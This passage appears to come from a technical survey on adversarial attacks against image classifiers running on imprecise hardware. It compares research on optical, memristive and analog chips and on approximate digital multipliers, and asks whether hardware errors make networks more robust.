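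In a linear model with errors that average zero, the best direction for this attack is the gradient of the exact network, and simulating many chips only helps the attacker choose how far to move the input. In a deep network, simulation can also improve the direction, because averaging flattens narrow peaks in the loss. The particular weaknesses that VADER exploits mostly cancel out in the average. Only the part of an attack's strength that comes from knowing a chip's errors is therefore specific to that chip.

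Designers already use the tools for such an attack to train optical networks. Sarantoglou and colleagues train a network by giving each phase shifter a bell curve of possible settings. At every step they draw one setting from each curve, compute the loss and adjust the curves to lower it. An attacker could draw phases in the same way but adjust the image to raise the loss. In a simulated network of 512 phase shifters, Sarantoglou and colleagues also used the widths of the curves to identify phases that mattered little, and could switch off 31% of the shifters. An attacker would hardly need to model the errors of those phases.

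Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, have already averaged gradients over simulated device noise in an attack with a different aim. Their attack, model inversion, tries to reconstruct what a typical training image of a class looks like. They attacked spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by short pulses, and simulated random variation in the memristive devices.

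The effect of hardware errors depended on where they occurred. Shifting the neurons' firing thresholds made the reconstructed images up to 51.8% more similar to the originals, while noise on the weights made the reconstructions worse. Disturbing the pulses mainly reduced the network's accuracy. Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone doesn't reveal how much information a chip leaks. Their results show that an attacker can optimize an input over many random draws even when the hardware is noisy and non-differentiable, but not how often averaged attacks cause misclassification.

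Nobody appears to have published a misclassification attack optimized over many simulated chips and then tested on several physical ones. The IBM experiment comes closest. Images made on a simulated chip also fooled the physical chip about as often, although the two chips had different errors.

Some evidence also suggests that attacks can be chip-specific. If the owner adapts each chip's weights to the offsets of its own converters, the chips no longer share exactly the same network. In a test on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to almost 0% on the chip it targeted. On other chips, the same kind of images left accuracy above 62% for one network and above 85% for another. However, Carlini–Wagner images tend to lie just past one chip's decision boundary. An attack that used all of a fixed perturbation budget and averaged over many adapted chips would be a harder test.

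### Approximate digital multipliers

Digital chips can also save energy by computing less accurately. An approximate multiplier uses simpler circuitry that sometimes gives a wrong product. For example, one that ignores the last binary digit of each number would compute 13 × 11 as 12 × 10 = 120 instead of 143. Every chip of that design makes the same mistake every time, so these circuits are useful for testing whether arithmetic errors protect a network without random noise or variation between chips.

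In *Defensive Approximation*, Guesmi and colleagues (2021) claimed that approximate multipliers make neural networks more robust to adversarial attacks. They simulated two image classifiers, LeNet-5 and AlexNet, with approximate multipliers and without retraining. They reported that robustness to attacks computed on the exact networks improved by up to 99% for LeNet-5 and 87% for AlexNet. As in the Purdue simulations, the attacker knew the weights but assumed exact multiplication.

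In another test, an attacker who knew about the approximate multiplier still succeeded, but had to change the images more, which lowered their peak signal-to-noise ratio by an average of 4 decibels. A drop of 4 decibels means the mean squared change was about 2.5 times as large (10^0.4), so a typical pixel value changed about 1.6 times as much. This benefit is much smaller than the first result suggests, and some of it may come from the attacker having trouble finding good gradients through an irregular multiplier.

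In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2022) concluded that approximation is not a universal defence. They simulated a range of approximate multipliers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran ten kinds of attack, again computed without knowledge of the approximation. In the most extreme case, an attack reduced the accuracy of an approximate network by 53% and that of the exact network by only 0.06%.

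Both sets of headline figures are extremes, so they don't show what a typical approximate multiplier does. They are compatible because an uninformed attack may fail when one multiplier's errors push the altered images back across the decision boundary, or succeed when another's push them further over it. The errors of a digital multiplier are fully known from its design, so an owner can find out in advance which will happen for a given network. The owner of analog chips would have to measure each chip.
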